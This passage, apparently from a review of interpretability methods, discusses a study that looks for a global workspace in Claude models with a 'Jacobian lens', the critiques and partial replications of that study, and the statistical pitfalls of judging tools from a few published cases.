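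Researchers will probably find small worlds and hubs easily, then see many of them disappear when they compare the network with random graphs that keep the layer order. The most promising use of the graph is to predict which components will take over after an ablation, because the answer is unknown beforehand and anyone can check it. If the graph predicts this no better than a count of components does, the borrowed tool has failed by the paper's own standard.

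### A global workspace in language models

According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain run unconsciously and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart to this workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

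Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation tends to make a model produce, now or later. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the layer, and combinations of a few such directions make up the *J-space*. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

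Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions only for their link to words, then tested whether the directions had other properties of a workspace. In a question about an ant's legs, replacing the "ant" direction with "spider" changed the answer from 6 to 8. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions impaired multi-step reasoning but left most routine abilities intact.

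*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does well on interventions and makes full use of access to the network. It also produced the prediction that, if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should improve its behaviour when nobody interrupts. The training did improve behaviour, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. In his *External commentary* on the paper (2026), Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory, but points out that other theories could have suggested the same training. He and two colleagues reproduced several of the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, some only weakly. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the model is less capable or because of experimental error.

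The assumptions of global workspace theory hold up less well in transformers. In the brain, the workspace depends on loops that send signals back and forth, but a transformer's layers run once in order for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, reports Erik Hoel's objection that the team dropped most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally accompany the ability to report.

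The baseline for comparison is also a problem. In the same commentary, Butlin and colleagues note that the lens selects directions with large effects on later outputs, which makes it less surprising that these directions influence many parts of the model. They see good evidence for a set of widely usable representations, but not yet for a single stream with shared rules for what enters it. A useful baseline would be directions that have equally large effects but don't correspond to words.

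In people, a faint image tends to enter awareness either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, propose a sharper test based on this pattern, in which a model is shown images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. In analyses added after their first draft, the J-space behaved similarly with ambiguous inputs, quickly settling on one interpretation.

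The lens does better than the theory on the six questions. Like sparse autoencoders, it will probably remain useful for finding hypotheses to test, and it takes fewer resources to build than they do. It will remain unclear whether the J-space is a global workspace until the theory predicts a result that an ordinary working memory would not produce.

### Few cases, hindsight and missing failures

Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns of answers, and the table has only 14 tools, so some combination of answers would separate the successes from the failures even if the questions had no predictive value. The tools are also not independent cases, because several underwent the same random-network test and some researchers worked on more than one tool.

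Hindsight is harder to correct for. The questions seem natural partly because the answers are already known. This is also true for Shapley values, because their problems were public long before anyone could apply these criteria to them.

Published work also gives a distorted sample. If 20 groups try a tool that finds nothing real, and each uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one gets a positive result is about 64%. Groups with positive results are the most likely to publish. Tools that found nothing from the start may never have appeared in print, so nobody knows whether they failed for the reasons listed here.

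Choosing cases because they failed skews the picture in the other direction. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) concluded that no finding in the field had held up over time. They discussed five lines of work, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, but not modular addition or fixed points. One of their examples does strengthen the case for testing on new data. The sentences that most activated a unit in BERT shared a clear pattern, but in another dataset the unit responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences.

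Recording the answers to the six questions before the results are known would make a fairer test. The proposal for transformer graphs makes this possible because its conditions for failure appeared before any of its experiments.
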